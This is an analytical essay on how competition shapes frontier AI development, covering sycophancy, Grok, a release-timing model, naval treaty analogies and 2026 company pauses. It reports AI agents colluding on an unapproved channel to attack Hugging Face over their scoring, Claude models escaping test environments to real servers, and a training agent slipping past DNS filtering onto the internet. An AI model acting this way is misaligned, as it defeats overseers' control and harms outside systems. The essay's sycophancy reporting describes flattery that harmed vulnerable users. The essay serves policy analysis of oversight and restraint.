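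Better evidence comes from later in the year. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered people less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". In the same message he wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By then OpenAI was letting customers choose a friendlier personality. Turley's message doesn't prove that competitive pressure was decisive in April, but it makes that more plausible.

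My best reading of the record, though a court could not adopt it, is that ordinary optimisation made the model sycophantic, and that competition may explain why OpenAI gave usage figures more weight than its testers' doubts. "Rushed" describes the 2024 launch better than the update, because OpenAI ran its usual checks on the update and then overruled one of them. More evidence may come out in court, since eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege that the company hurried from one release to the next with too little testing, and they treat sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

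### Competing with similar models

When the leading models are about equally good, companies have to win customers in other ways, such as on price. Open models come close to the leaders for much less money, so a frontier company that can't stay clearly ahead has to cut prices or offer something else. Low prices can also attract uses that a developer didn't plan for. Herald Business reports that xAI's Grok coding model received many requests for pornographic material, apparently because it cost less than the general model.

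Companies also compete over release dates. Between 12 and 24 November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released new frontier models. According to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by the Associated Press (2025), Altman responded to Google's model with a "code red". He told staff to postpone other products and improve the speed, reliability and personalisation of ChatGPT, which was already on sale.

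Companies launch new features quickly, and the features often fail soon after. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes an AI feature in Google Earth that lasted a day and an Instagram photo tool that lasted a week. OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents inside ChatGPT, on 1 October 2026.

Competition for users' time produced the clearest case of 2026. Grok had long ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store. In a Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report that Musk pressed staff to make it more popular and championed a new measure, "user active seconds". xAI loosened its rules on sexual content and released companion characters instructed to hold users' attention through jealousy and emotion. Staff who labelled training examples had once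 skipped explicit material but now worked with it. For most of 2025, the company's AI safety team had two or three people.

In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X, the social network. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that such tools could produce illegal images. According to the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, about three a second, including an estimated 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors. Grok's daily downloads were 72% higher in early January than on the same days in December, and it reached the app store's top ten, though publicity from the scandal probably caused some of the increase.

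xAI needed new rules and features for this, and a limit on training would have left it free to introduce them. Competition gave it a motive, but OpenAI and Google were competing for the same users and kept stricter limits on images. Musk's own preferences must explain part of the difference.

### A model of when to release

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models the contest over dates. Two companies start developing a model at the same moment, and each chooses when to release. Quality improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a better model does less harm. Whoever releases first gets a larger share of the market. A company's payoff is

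e^(−rt) × quality × market share

where t is the release time and r is the rate at which later profits lose value. In Qi's main example r is 0.1, quality is 1 − e^(−t), harm is (1 − quality)², and the first company to release gets 70% of the market. The units of time have no calendar meaning.

A company without rivals would wait until time 2.40 to release. With a rival, it can release first and take 70%, or let the rival release first, wait until 2.40 and take 30%. At time 0.38, both options are worth about 0.21. After that, each company would rather release first, so competition moves the first release from 2.40 to 0.38.

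| Situation | Release time | Quality, as a share of the maximum | Harm, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition without rules | 0.38 | 32% | 47% |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% | 21% |
| Credible promises to wait | 2.40 | 91% | 0.8% |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 93% | 0.5% |

The minimum standard does best because a company gains nothing by hurrying to release a model that it isn't yet allowed to sell. Qi also concludes that both companies would release together at 0.38, and treats the cluster of releases in November 2025 as confirmation. The payoffs don't support this, because if both released at 0.38, each would get half the market, worth about 0.15, and either could get 0.21 by waiting. One early release followed by a much later one fits the model better.

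Qi finds that a mandatory waiting period between announcing that a model is finished and releasing it would make the released models worse. Since everyone waits equally long, the first company to announce is also the first to release, so companies race to announce. Qi assumes that a company must freeze its model while it waits, as a drug company must during a regulator's review, and concludes that companies will announce earlier by the length of the wait. With a wait of 0.19, they would announce at 0.19 and still release at 0.38, but with quality at 17% instead of 32%.

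The contest does move, but the drop in quality doesn't follow from Qi's equations. The wait delays both companies' payoffs equally, so it cancels out when a company compares going first with going second. A company that announced first at 0.19 would earn about 0.12, but it would earn 0.21 by letting its rival go first. Neither would announce before 0.38. Customers would get the same model as they would without the rule, but they would get it later.

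Qi expects a delay to help if companies are allowed to keep improving the model during the wait. By the same arithmetic, a short delay wouldn't help, because a company could announce an unfinished model at 0.19, keep working on it and release it at 0.38, exactly when it would have without the rule. Only a wait longer than 0.38 would change anything. So in both versions, a short waiting period doesn't improve the model unless someone uses the time to test it and can stop the release.

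This matters for pacing proposals that would restrict a company's use of a new model in its own research for a waiting period. Companies would race to finish training, because the waiting period starts then. If post-training didn't restart the period, a company could declare a model finished after pretraining and improve it during the wait. But if every update restarted it, companies would have a reason to make fewer, larger updates.

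Cheap near-frontier models would slow the race Qi describes if they reduced the advantage of going first. Lowering the first-mover share from 70% to 60% raises the release time in the formula from 0.38 to about 0.72. But Qi also finds that a leader who expects a slower rival to give its model away will release sooner, to earn what it can before that happens. Having more competitors also makes the release earlier.

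The largest simplification is the assumption that development always makes a model safer. Further development made GPT-4o sycophantic, and the version OpenAI returned to was better at mathematics and still flattered people. HH, the sycophantic update, had also passed OpenAI's safety tests, so a minimum standard that missed the same problem would have allowed its release.

### What a company can take back

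OpenAI removed HH within days, but more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company kept GPT-4o as the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Few of these cases can be attributed to the days when HH was in use, and nobody can say how many would have happened anyway. Withdrawing a product stops it from causing further harm, but can't reverse earlier harm such as a death or the copying of an image.

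A company cannot fix some failures in frontier training by withdrawing a product. OpenAI did not discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 until days after it happened, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four non-profit groups brought against five AI developers. The attack did not involve customers. A thief who copies a model's parameters can keep them for good, and a company that uses a subtly misaligned model to build its successor may pass on the fault before anyone finds it. If a training restraint made such failures rarer but led to more bad product updates, many people would accept the trade-off.

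Others would reject the comparison. The Post reported in 2024 that many AI researchers considered existential risks speculative and a distraction from more pressing harms, and ChatGPT harmed real people. The attack in July shows that a model can do damage before its launch, but OpenAI could still stop it, so the incident was far from a permanent loss of control. The contrast is also weaker for products that act on their own. A developer can end a chatbot's flattery by switching it off, but an agent working for a customer may have deleted files or broken into another system before the developer does so.

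## Warships after the Washington Naval Treaty

No agreement limited AI training when OpenAI shortened its tests or tuned GPT-4o, so those cases can only suggest what companies would do under one. From 1922 to 1936, the world's five largest navies had an agreement that limited their most powerful weapon, the battleship, but left several other weapons almost unrestricted.

After the First World War the United States planned a fleet of 50 modern battleships. Japan approved a programme of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers (faster but less heavily armoured ships), and in 1921 Britain planned eight ships of these types. None of the three governments was keen to pay for them. Fanning (1994) writes in *Peace and Disarmament* that the navy was the largest item in Japan's postwar budget and the largest single expense in America's. The wish to save money was a principal reason the powers met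 in Washington in November 1921.

### What the 1922 treaty limited

The official text, *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of replacement battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few named exceptions, none of the five countries could start building one for ten years. Aircraft carriers had their own tonnage limits.

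The rule for cruisers was much looser. Cruisers were fast, medium-sized warships that scouted for the fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping. Each could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but a country could build as many as it liked, along with any number of destroyers and submarines.

The negotiators knew about this gap. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had proposed applying the same ratios to smaller ships. Britain wanted 450,000 tons of cruisers to protect its empire and would have allowed the Americans only 300,000. France also objected to Hughes's proposal. The negotiators gave up on limiting numbers and instead agreed on a maximum size for each ship, large enough for Britain to keep the cruisers it was already building.

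The treaty's negotiators also had to decide how far navies could improve the battleships they kept. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to each ship for protection against aircraft and submarines, but most navies could not change the side armour or fit bigger guns. The Americans then proposed to make some of their existing guns tilt higher to increase their range. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) calls the resulting debate with Britain acrimonious. An agreement on AI training would raise much the same question about how far developers could improve their existing models through post-training.

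### Fewer battleships, more cruisers

The battleship race stopped almost at once. Two days after the signing, the US Navy struck the half-built USS Washington from its list, and in 1924 it sank the hull as a target. Japan gave up four planned ships of 47,500 tons with 18-inch guns.

Competition in cruisers increased. In September 1925 a newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past reported that the British navy had 40 modern cruisers, the Japanese 19 and the American nine. It predicted a new race, because naval experts everywhere were putting as much speed and striking power as possible into ships of 10,000 tons. That maximum had become the normal size because no navy wanted a new cruiser weaker than the ones its rivals could legally build. According to Pen and Sword's *Warships After London*, the French and Japanese in particular used cruisers and submarines to make up for having fewer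 battleships.

| Country | Battleship tonnage allowed, 1922 | Battleships and battlecruisers scrapped or cancelled | 8-inch cruisers being built or planned, 1927 | Most 8-inch cruisers allowed, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 30 | 8 | 18 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 23 | 13 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 17 | 8 | 12 |

In 1927 the three governments met in Geneva to close the gap. The Americans proposed a limit of 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers for themselves and for Britain. They had few overseas bases, so they wanted large ships with a long range. Britain had bases around the world and long shipping routes to patrol, so it wanted many small cruisers and a strict limit on large ones. It asked for at least 70 cruisers, which the American delegation estimated at 600,000 tons. The Americans would not go above 400,000, and the conference broke up after six weeks. *The Road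 to the 1930 London Naval Conference* reports that the governments blamed their technical specialists and decided that specialists should only advise in future.

The United States responded by building cruisers. Braisted counts 33 built, under construction or authorised by February 1929, 23 of them with 8-inch guns.

Negotiators then looked for a "yardstick", a formula for converting large cruisers into equivalent tonnage of small ones. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's authority on arms limitation, valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun because it fired faster. He also thought a cruiser kept 60% of its value at the end of its life, while the navy's General Board, a group of senior officers, put the figure at 50%. Braisted credits the idea with bringing the two governments back to the table, although American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the World Wars,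 1919–1939* notes that no yardstick ever appeared. Comparing OpenAI's pretraining loss with Anthropic's presents a similar problem.

The three powers finally agreed in London in April 1930. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936 and also limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain accepted 339,000 tons of cruisers, far less than it had wanted three years earlier, and the United States accepted 323,500. France and Italy did not accept the new limits, so the treaty let any of the three build more if an outside power's construction threatened its security. The other two could then increase their fleets in proportion.

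When the treaty closed one gap by limiting the number of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, competition shifted again, to cruisers with guns of that size or smaller. Japan built the Mogami class with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches and later replaced them with 8-inch guns.

### How the system ended

Japan wanted a fleet 70% as large as America's but settled for 60% in battleships, partly because Britain and the United States promised not to build new bases in much of the Pacific. Many Japanese officers never accepted these terms. Records listed by Cultural Japan show that Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and that it walked out of a naval conference in London on 15 January 1936. The Washington treaty and the 1930 London treaty both lapsed at the end of 1936.

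According to the U.S. Naval Institute, few people seemed troubled at the time. British and American leaders were sure they would win a race, and the Los Angeles Times wrote cheerfully, "So now for a naval race!" Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty without Japan, which in 1937 refused to accept the treaty's 14-inch limit on guns. That November, Japan began building the Yamato, which would carry the 18-inch guns Japan had given up in 1922.

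### The Tomozuru

The London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan had planned a class of 1,000-ton destroyers, but they would not fit within its tonnage limit. According to Kobayashi, in *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, the navy turned instead to the Chidori class of torpedo boats, which were small enough to be exempt. It wanted them to do a destroyer's work, with three 12.7 cm guns, four torpedo tubes and a speed of 30 knots.

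The designers saved weight with light alloys and welding. But they used the same type of gun turret as a full-sized destroyer, and naval departments kept asking for more elaborate weapons. The result was a light hull with heavy equipment high above the water.

When a ship leans over, the upward push of the water shifts towards its lower side, while its weight still pulls down through its centre of gravity. Together the two forces turn the ship upright. At small angles the strength of this effect is

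W × GM × sin θ

where W is the ship's weight and θ is the angle at which it leans. GM, the metacentric height, is the distance from the centre of gravity up to the metacentre, a point fixed mainly by the shape of the hull. Raising the centre of gravity by 30 cm takes 30 cm off GM. If a boat had a GM of 80 cm to begin with (an invented figure), it would lose nearly 40% of its ability to right itself. At larger angles the effect weakens, and past a certain point it reverses and the ship rolls over.

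The navy had warnings. Shipbuilders normally checked a warship's weight throughout construction, but they did not test the first boat, Chidori, until after its launch in April 1933. It was 30 tons too heavy, and its centre of gravity was 30 cm higher than expected. In a trial that autumn it rolled more than 30 degrees during a moderate turn at 28 knots, and the crew abandoned the test. The navy added bulges to the sides of the hull and accepted the boat after it passed trials in a sharper turn and in bad weather.

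It gave the Tomozuru the same treatment and completed it on 24 February 1934. Sixteen days later, the boat was returning from a night exercise in a storm near Sasebo. It carried a full load of torpedoes but little of the fuel and water that would have added weight low in the hull. Waves struck from behind at nearly the boat's natural rolling rhythm, so the rolls grew until it capsized, killing a hundred men.

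An inquiry reported within three weeks and blamed poor stability. The navy then reviewed all its ships, remodelled existing ones during 1934 and 1935, and reconsidered the designs of those under construction. Navypedia reports that the torpedo boats lost more than 60 tons of armament. Their speed fell to 28 knots, and the navy completed only four of the 20 boats it had planned.

The review missed a weakness that showed in September 1935, when a typhoon hit the Fourth Fleet during manoeuvres and broke the bows off two destroyers. Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident* explains that the designers, like shipbuilders everywhere, had assumed waves 20 times as long as they were high. The typhoon's waves were only about ten times as long as high, which raised the stress on the front of the hull by 69%. Two months earlier, an officer had found wrinkled deck plates on a ship of the same class. He concluded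 that the hulls were too weak and advised the navy to reconsider sending these destroyers on the manoeuvres. His superior overruled him for fear of embarrassment, and the navy strengthened only the ship he had examined.

Kobayashi attributes both disasters partly to the treaties, because a navy with a fixed tonnage wanted more fighting power from every ton. This is convincing for the torpedo boats, since the exemption determined their size, but less so for the destroyers, which had been in service for seven years and so were designed before any treaty limited destroyers. If the treaties contributed to the destroyers' weakness, they did so indirectly, by leaving Japan with fewer battleships and more reason to get the most out of its other ships.

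Naval officers and kings can overload a ship even without a treaty. The Swedish warship Vasa capsized on its first voyage in 1628 with 64 cannons aboard. Kobayashi also describes how three American destroyers with nearly empty fuel tanks sank in a typhoon in 1944. Japan had kept its own findings secret, so the US Navy could not have learned from them.

### What the treaties achieved

Fanning credits the Washington conference with slowing the race in battleships and carriers. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the system failed to halt naval rivalry, and that its breakdown exposed the weakness of an agreement that left out some regions and some kinds of weapons. Hall also credits the system with letting Britain give up its naval supremacy to the United States with very little friction, though nobody had intended this.

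These judgements are compatible, because the cruiser race was smaller than the battleship race it replaced. The 23 heavy cruisers in the American programme of 1929, at 10,000 tons each, came to 230,000 tons, less than seven battleships of the maximum size. In 1921 the General Board wanted a battle fleet of a million tons, almost twice what the treaty allowed. Even if the treaty caused the whole heavy cruiser programme, which is unlikely, the United States built far less than its admirals had asked for.

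It's harder to say how much of that saving came from the treaty. Congress had already turned against the big battleship programme, and Britain could hardly afford its own. Navies started building battleships again in the mid-1930s as the treaty system collapsed, which suggests the limits had been holding them back. But Germany was rearming by then and Japan had seized Manchuria, so governments also had new reasons to build.

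Braisted finds that the treaty did not dispel the U.S. Navy General Board's anxiety about Britain and Japan. In 1925 the Board opposed extending the building holiday and rejected any limit on cruisers, because it thought such a limit would strengthen Britain's position at sea.

### Warheads after SALT I

The United States and the Soviet Union repeated the pattern with nuclear missiles. In May 1972 they signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The United States had 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The limits at sea were 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, provided that each side retired older launchers as it approached them. The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The American Minuteman III already carried three that could hit separate targets, and the submarine-launched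 Poseidon usually carried about ten. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union deployed missiles carrying four to ten. By common estimates, which include bombs on aircraft, the American strategic arsenal grew from about 5,700 warheads in 1972 to about 9,200 in 1979, and the Soviet one from about 2,500 to about 5,000.

American engineers developed missiles with multiple warheads in the 1960s, partly to overwhelm missile defences, and the United States deployed them two years before the SALT I freeze. But the freeze left extra warheads as the obvious way to keep expanding, and unlike the cruisers of the 1920s, they added directly to the force that the agreement was meant to contain. SALT I is therefore a closer parallel than the naval treaties to a limit on pretraining that permits unlimited post-training, because a developer could keep the same base model and get much more out of it.

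### How far the comparison with AI holds

The maximum size for a cruiser soon became the standard size, and a cap on training runs could likewise become the standard for developers that can afford to reach it. The torpedo boats resemble the small, heavily post-trained models that Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to produce. His evidence against these models is preliminary, whereas the Japanese navy could measure the fault in its boats in centimetres. The navy also had a strong reason to correct the fault, because its own sailors drowned. A company may have less reason to act if an unsafe model mainly harms people outside it.

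Inspectors would find AI much harder to measure than warships. A battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could watch, and the 1922 treaty required each government to tell the others when it laid down a replacement and how large the ship would be. Even so, Italy built cruisers of more than 11,000 tons, above the treaty's limit of 10,000. At Geneva the British revealed that they had been using a different definition of a ton, and that their battleships came to about 604,000 tons by the treaty's definition. A company can post-train a model inside an ordinary data centre, and rivals can see nothing until the release.

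The treaty banned its five signatories from giving or selling warships to foreign navies, and few other countries could build a large one. The signatories could therefore restrain nearly all the battleships that mattered. AI models, unlike battleships, can be downloaded, so under an agreement among the leading AI developers, anyone who had already copied a near-frontier model would still have it.

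Another difference is that governments paid for cruisers out of taxes and were often glad of an excuse to build fewer, which probably limited the race that had shifted to cruisers. AI companies earn revenue from the activities that a training limit would leave unrestricted, and that revenue could fund further competition in them.

The last difference is that AI models, unlike warships, help to build their successors. Japan's cruisers of the 1920s did not speed up work on the Yamato, and a navy that fell a year behind in cruisers was still only a year behind later. If a limit on training pushed effort into post-training, the improved models could add to the stock of unused improvements that Lifland warns about.

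## The company pauses and pledges of 2026

Unlike the naval powers, which restrained one another by treaty, the AI companies that tried restraint in 2026 had no such agreement. Each company decided for itself what to stop, for how long, and when to tell anyone.

Employees of the AI companies acted before their employers did. In July 2026 they published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about competitive pressure. The letter was not binding, but it showed that many of the people who build frontier models were willing to say publicly that the work was going too fast.

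OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which the agents should have had no contact with one another. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how OpenAI was scoring the agents. Amodei later warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

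According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs that summer and found three in which Claude models had escaped a badly configured test environment and reached real servers. One case involved a malicious package uploaded to a public library of Python code. The two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused training it considered unnecessary.

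### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported that month. Reinforcement learning trains agents to pursue a score, so pausing it was sensible after an attack that seems to have been about scoring. The pause didn't cover pretraining or the products OpenAI was selling.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training was working on a search task in which it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of the domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. In July, the company took days to discover the attack on Hugging Face.

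OpenAI stopped that training run. Its safety case, the documented argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption had failed. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and searched for other weaknesses.

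ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models kept running. The wording also left OpenAI free to train less capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says the pause ended on 1 October. It also says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

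OpenAI lost more than those eleven days to the incident, because it decided to start a new run with more alignment work rather than resume the one in which the agent had escaped. The old run had already penalised escapes of this kind, so more of the same training might not have helped.

Neither pause is good evidence about racing pressure. A company whose agents have just escaped has reasons to stop that are unrelated to its rivals, because a second escape could hurt outsiders and bring lawsuits. OpenAI also kept competing on products, and began rolling out Dots, its system of autonomous agents, on the day the pause ended. It must have planned that launch well in advance, so the launch doesn't show competition shifting from training to products, but customers may barely notice a training pause of this length.

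### The September statements

Between the two pauses, the heads of the leading companies publicly supported slowing down. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's appeal for a slower race. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. One was the Hugging Face attack, which he thought every frontier company should treat as its own. The other was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according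 to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

He also answered an old objection to pauses, that researchers wouldn't know what to do with the time. He thinks the objection was right in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

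His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that an employee has.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which it could do alone. Evaluators had started work there by the end of November.

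Sam Altman replied within hours that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok, wrote "Dario is right" (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed (Trent, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, 2026). Altman acknowledged that a shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to keep public confidence (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

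Altman's promise, made the same day, is a clear example of one company matching another's safety measure. But it committed his company to little, because an evaluator working inside the company doesn't delay a training run unless someone has the authority to stop it. The broader agreement among the chief executives committed them to even less, because Amodei hadn't yet said how much he wanted anyone to slow down.

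President Trump rejected the idea two days after the essay, calling its premise a "sick conspiracy". He had already said that pacing would help China. Grech complained on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended their position since.

### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. If three companies agreed to delay better models, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, even if their reasons were good. Amodei's second step therefore needed the government's permission. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that he asked for an antitrust waiver and that there was nobody in Europe to ask for one.

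On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. That is true of evaluators and testing, but less obviously true of a joint limit on training.

Parallel statements usually aren't enough to prove an agreement, so the plaintiffs will need evidence that the companies coordinated. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, which ought to help the defence. But the suit can do harm even if it fails, because it gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing what would make a slowdown work, such as how long it should last and how each could check on the others. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business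 group, asked antitrust experts about the problem. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Companies in Gan's model race much harder when they decide separately, and antitrust law pushes real companies towards deciding separately. So if each company did little that autumn, we learn how companies behave without an agreement, but not much about how they would behave under one.

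### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force. The accord includes voluntary controls and audits but does not address the speed of AI development. This avoided the legal problem and meant that the president, who had just rejected pacing, could support the accord without contradicting himself. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators across the industry.

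Most restraints on training are meant to relieve time pressure on developers, in the hope that they will then be more careful. The accord calls for that care directly, without limiting the race. An auditor inside the company could see and report a decision to give testers days instead of months, or the use of reinforcement learning environments that nobody has checked properly. If all the signatories face similar audits, none of them falls behind the others by complying, so the accord could protect some safety work even though the race continues.

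The accord is weakest when a company is about to lose its lead, which is when the pressure to race is strongest. Such a company gains by skipping a slow test and risks only embarrassment under the accord. The accord therefore doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. Near-frontier developers outside the accord don't have to pay for audits and can use the savings to cut their prices.

Public statements were a poor way to confirm pauses in 2026. Auditors could still make a later agreement more credible by confirming a pause that outsiders can't observe. Fudenberg and Koh hope embedded evaluators will do this.

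### What Anthropic held back

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. He denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

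This delay resembles a safety gate more than a flat pause, since it has a minimum length but is supposed to end only when the work is done. However, Anthropic alone decides whether it has met the standard.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause was to last until its filters against misuse improved, and it delayed some launches, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it did more testing. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this waiting period an experiment, and he recommends that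 a law set one of 60 to 90 days.

Smaller-scale research continued. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects this research to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and all four stayed on sale.

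That schedule made some people suspicious. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its time and compute post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would be egregious, and that someone inside the company would expose it. Anthropic had also been publicly listed for eleven days, so misleading investors about its plans could have been expensive. Outsiders can't rule the suspicion out entirely because they don't know the original schedule, but a routine gap between training runs wouldn't require a company to reassign its best engineers.

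Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which is one piece of evidence that caution need not frighten shareholders. But a share price can move for many reasons in one day, and the delay won't reduce sales until the next model would have been ready.

The November delay also seems inconsistent with the policy change in February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because stopping alone made little sense, since in November it did stop something alone. It was slightly ahead at the time, with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the public index, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take more safety precautions than a company that is level with its rivals. Anthropic also gave up little enough that it could expect to keep most of its lead.

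### What the time and staff were used for

More than 100 technical employees, including several of the most senior leaders of capabilities work, are moving from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens of others moved indefinitely in the preceding months.

Security was the first of the stated purposes. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the number is hard to judge without knowing how many were serious. According to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), Anthropic was also using Claude to write more of its own software so that it would depend less on other companies' code.

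On alignment, 爱范儿 reports that Anthropic staff were cleaning up the pretraining data and the reinforcement learning environments, whose faults the company has linked to some of its incidents. Before using major new algorithms in training, the company also began to assess how they affect alignment and how easily people can monitor a model. If that assessment can block an algorithm, it restrains capabilities research in a way that delaying one training run doesn't.

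The transfers of staff to safety work may matter more than the dates. If 100 people spend six weeks on safety, they do more than eleven person-years of work, and they aren't improving capabilities in the meantime. A six-week delay with everyone in their old jobs would have achieved much less.

### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The median estimate is that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic keeps the 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

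Much of the reason 42 days achieve less than 14 is that research continues during the delay. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, six weeks of progress lets a developer reach the same capability with about 19% less compute. A training run that would have taken 90 days in November would take about 73 in January, so the model would be 25 days late instead of 42. This rough illustration is consistent with Amodei's expectation of making up some, but far from all, of the delay.

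Lifland's estimate is lower still because it concerns when AI becomes dangerous, which doesn't depend on one model, whereas Amodei was writing about when the next model will be ready. Anthropic can keep post-training its existing models and testing ideas for later ones, and it can use the compute it had reserved for pretraining to run experiments. By the time a later model crosses a dangerous threshold, the company may have recovered nearly all of the lost time.

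A waiting period recurs with every model generation, so its effects can add up in a way that those of a single long delay don't. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, researchers who spend a 14-day wait using the older model do work that would have taken about 9.3 days with the new one, and so lose about 4.7 days. Over six generations they lose 28 days, which is less than the 84 days of waiting because they keep working with the older model. These numbers are invented for illustration, and Lifland's model is much more detailed.

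The comparison is a little unfair to the pretraining delay, because Anthropic has imposed that delay, whereas it has promised the waiting period only as an experiment. The larger figures assume that the waiting period continues for years or for as long as the takeoff lasts. The waiting period also applies only to models that advance the frontier, so Anthropic has to decide which updates count.

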